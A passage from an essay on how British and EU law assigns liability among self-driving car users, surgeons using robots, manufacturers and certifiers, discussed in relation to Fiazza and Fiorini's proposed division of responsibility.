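Of the rules for cars, Britain's Act assigns responsibility most clearly. It defines a "user-in-charge" as a person in an authorised vehicle who may have to take over for part of the journey. While the car drives itself, the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how it drives, and the user-in-charge is not.

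The user must respond when the car asks her to take over. According to Mondaq, authorisation must secure certain conditions for such a "transition demand", as far as reasonably practicable. Any lawful user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare. The car must drive safely and legally during that time and alert her again at the end. If she still doesn't take control, the car must handle that safely.

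This is very close to an assume-guarantee contract. Suppose a car gives its user ten seconds to respond. If it hits someone after five seconds, she keeps her immunity. If it hits someone after fifteen, she may be responsible as the driver, but investigators would also ask why the car didn't deal safely with her failure to respond. Under the British rules, a car with as little time as the one in Tempe would have to brake by itself.

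The immunity also doesn't cover offences unrelated to driving, or tampering with the system and using it inappropriately. The vehicle's insurer pays victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims don't have to wait for a court to settle who was at fault.

The Act also makes it an offence for the company to give false or misleading safety information about its vehicles, or to destroy or alter information to mislead. A nominated individual can also be liable. These offences matter because an authority can't assess what it doesn't know about, as the certification of MCAS showed.

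EU road rules do not allocate criminal liability for automated driving, so for now, whether a user is prosecuted depends on national law. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected criminal law, and proposes a way to allocate this liability.

### The surgeon's position

Surgeons have no comparable immunity. A patient suing for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. The test depends on what the surgeon knew and could have done, so in principle she isn't liable for a mistake that no surgeon could have detected.

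If a surgeon sees that the bowel is swollen but lets the robot sew a single layer of stitches, and the join leaks, a court could well find her negligent, because a reasonable colleague would have stopped the robot. In the case of the hidden tumour, she would have a good defence, though she might still be at fault for using the robot at all if she knew its estimates were unreliable.

In practice the surgeon may bear more of the liability than this suggests. Her decisions are recorded in the patient's notes and another surgeon can assess them, whereas proving a flaw in a neural network takes specialists and access to the developer's data. American law can also protect the manufacturer. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims over a device's design. Most surgical robots have reached the market through a less demanding process,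 which blocks fewer claims.

Warning the surgeon doesn't always fulfill a manufacturer's duty to warn. In 2017 the Washington State Supreme Court ruled that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot had a duty to warn the hospital that bought it, even though it had warned the surgeon. The hospital decides who may operate with the robot, so it needs to know the risks.

### Europe's new product liability rules

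The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several of its rules reduce the risk that a supervisor becomes a crumple zone:

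- The manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because somebody else, such as a surgeon, also made a mistake.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or its link to the harm, provided the victim shows that this is likely.
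- The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

A patient with a leaking bowel could therefore claim full compensation from the robot's manufacturer even if the surgeon should have stepped in. The manufacturer might then be able to recover part of the money from the surgeon under national law, so the directive protects the patient better than it protects the surgeon. It also leaves medical negligence claims to national law.

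The rules on evidence increase developers' liability risk when a system's decisions are opaque, because a manufacturer that can't explain its robot's choice risks a presumption against it. A manufacturer with good audit logs can show which decision went wrong, or that the robot did what it should have. The rules therefore encourage developers to build the kind of traceable system that Fiazza and Fiorini want, although the directive doesn't require interpretable models.

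### Does the law support the proposed division?

Britain's road rules closely follow Fiazza and Fiorini's view that users should be responsible only for operating the machine as agreed. The rules can limit users' responsibility in this way because the car must be safe without supervision and the user may lawfully stop watching the road.

Surgery is different because the surgeon is watching the patient and may have information the robot lacks. Immunity would let her ignore swelling she can see. The negligence test gives a better result because it depends on what a competent person could have done with the information she had. That test supports the milder version of the rule, which limits blame for decisions the user couldn't judge, but not the stricter version, which would stop her from intervening.

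Both the British Act and the EU directive strongly support the view that developers should answer for the system itself. The law does much less to make certifiers share responsibility. Public regulators are often hard to sue over an approval, but courts have sometimes held private certifiers responsible. French courts have found the certification company TÜV Rheinland negligent over PIP breast implants, which contained industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had approved the manufacturer's quality system.

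More liability might make certifiers more careful, but it could also lead them to reject machines that are safer than the people they would replace. Liability would also do little good if a manufacturer withheld the facts certifiers needed. Requiring manufacturers to disclose those facts, backed by penalties like those in Britain, is probably a better first step.

The law also separates compensating a victim from finding the cause of the harm, a distinction that Fiazza and Fiorini's paper doesn't make clearly. An insurer or manufacturer can pay the victim long before anyone knows which decision caused the harm.
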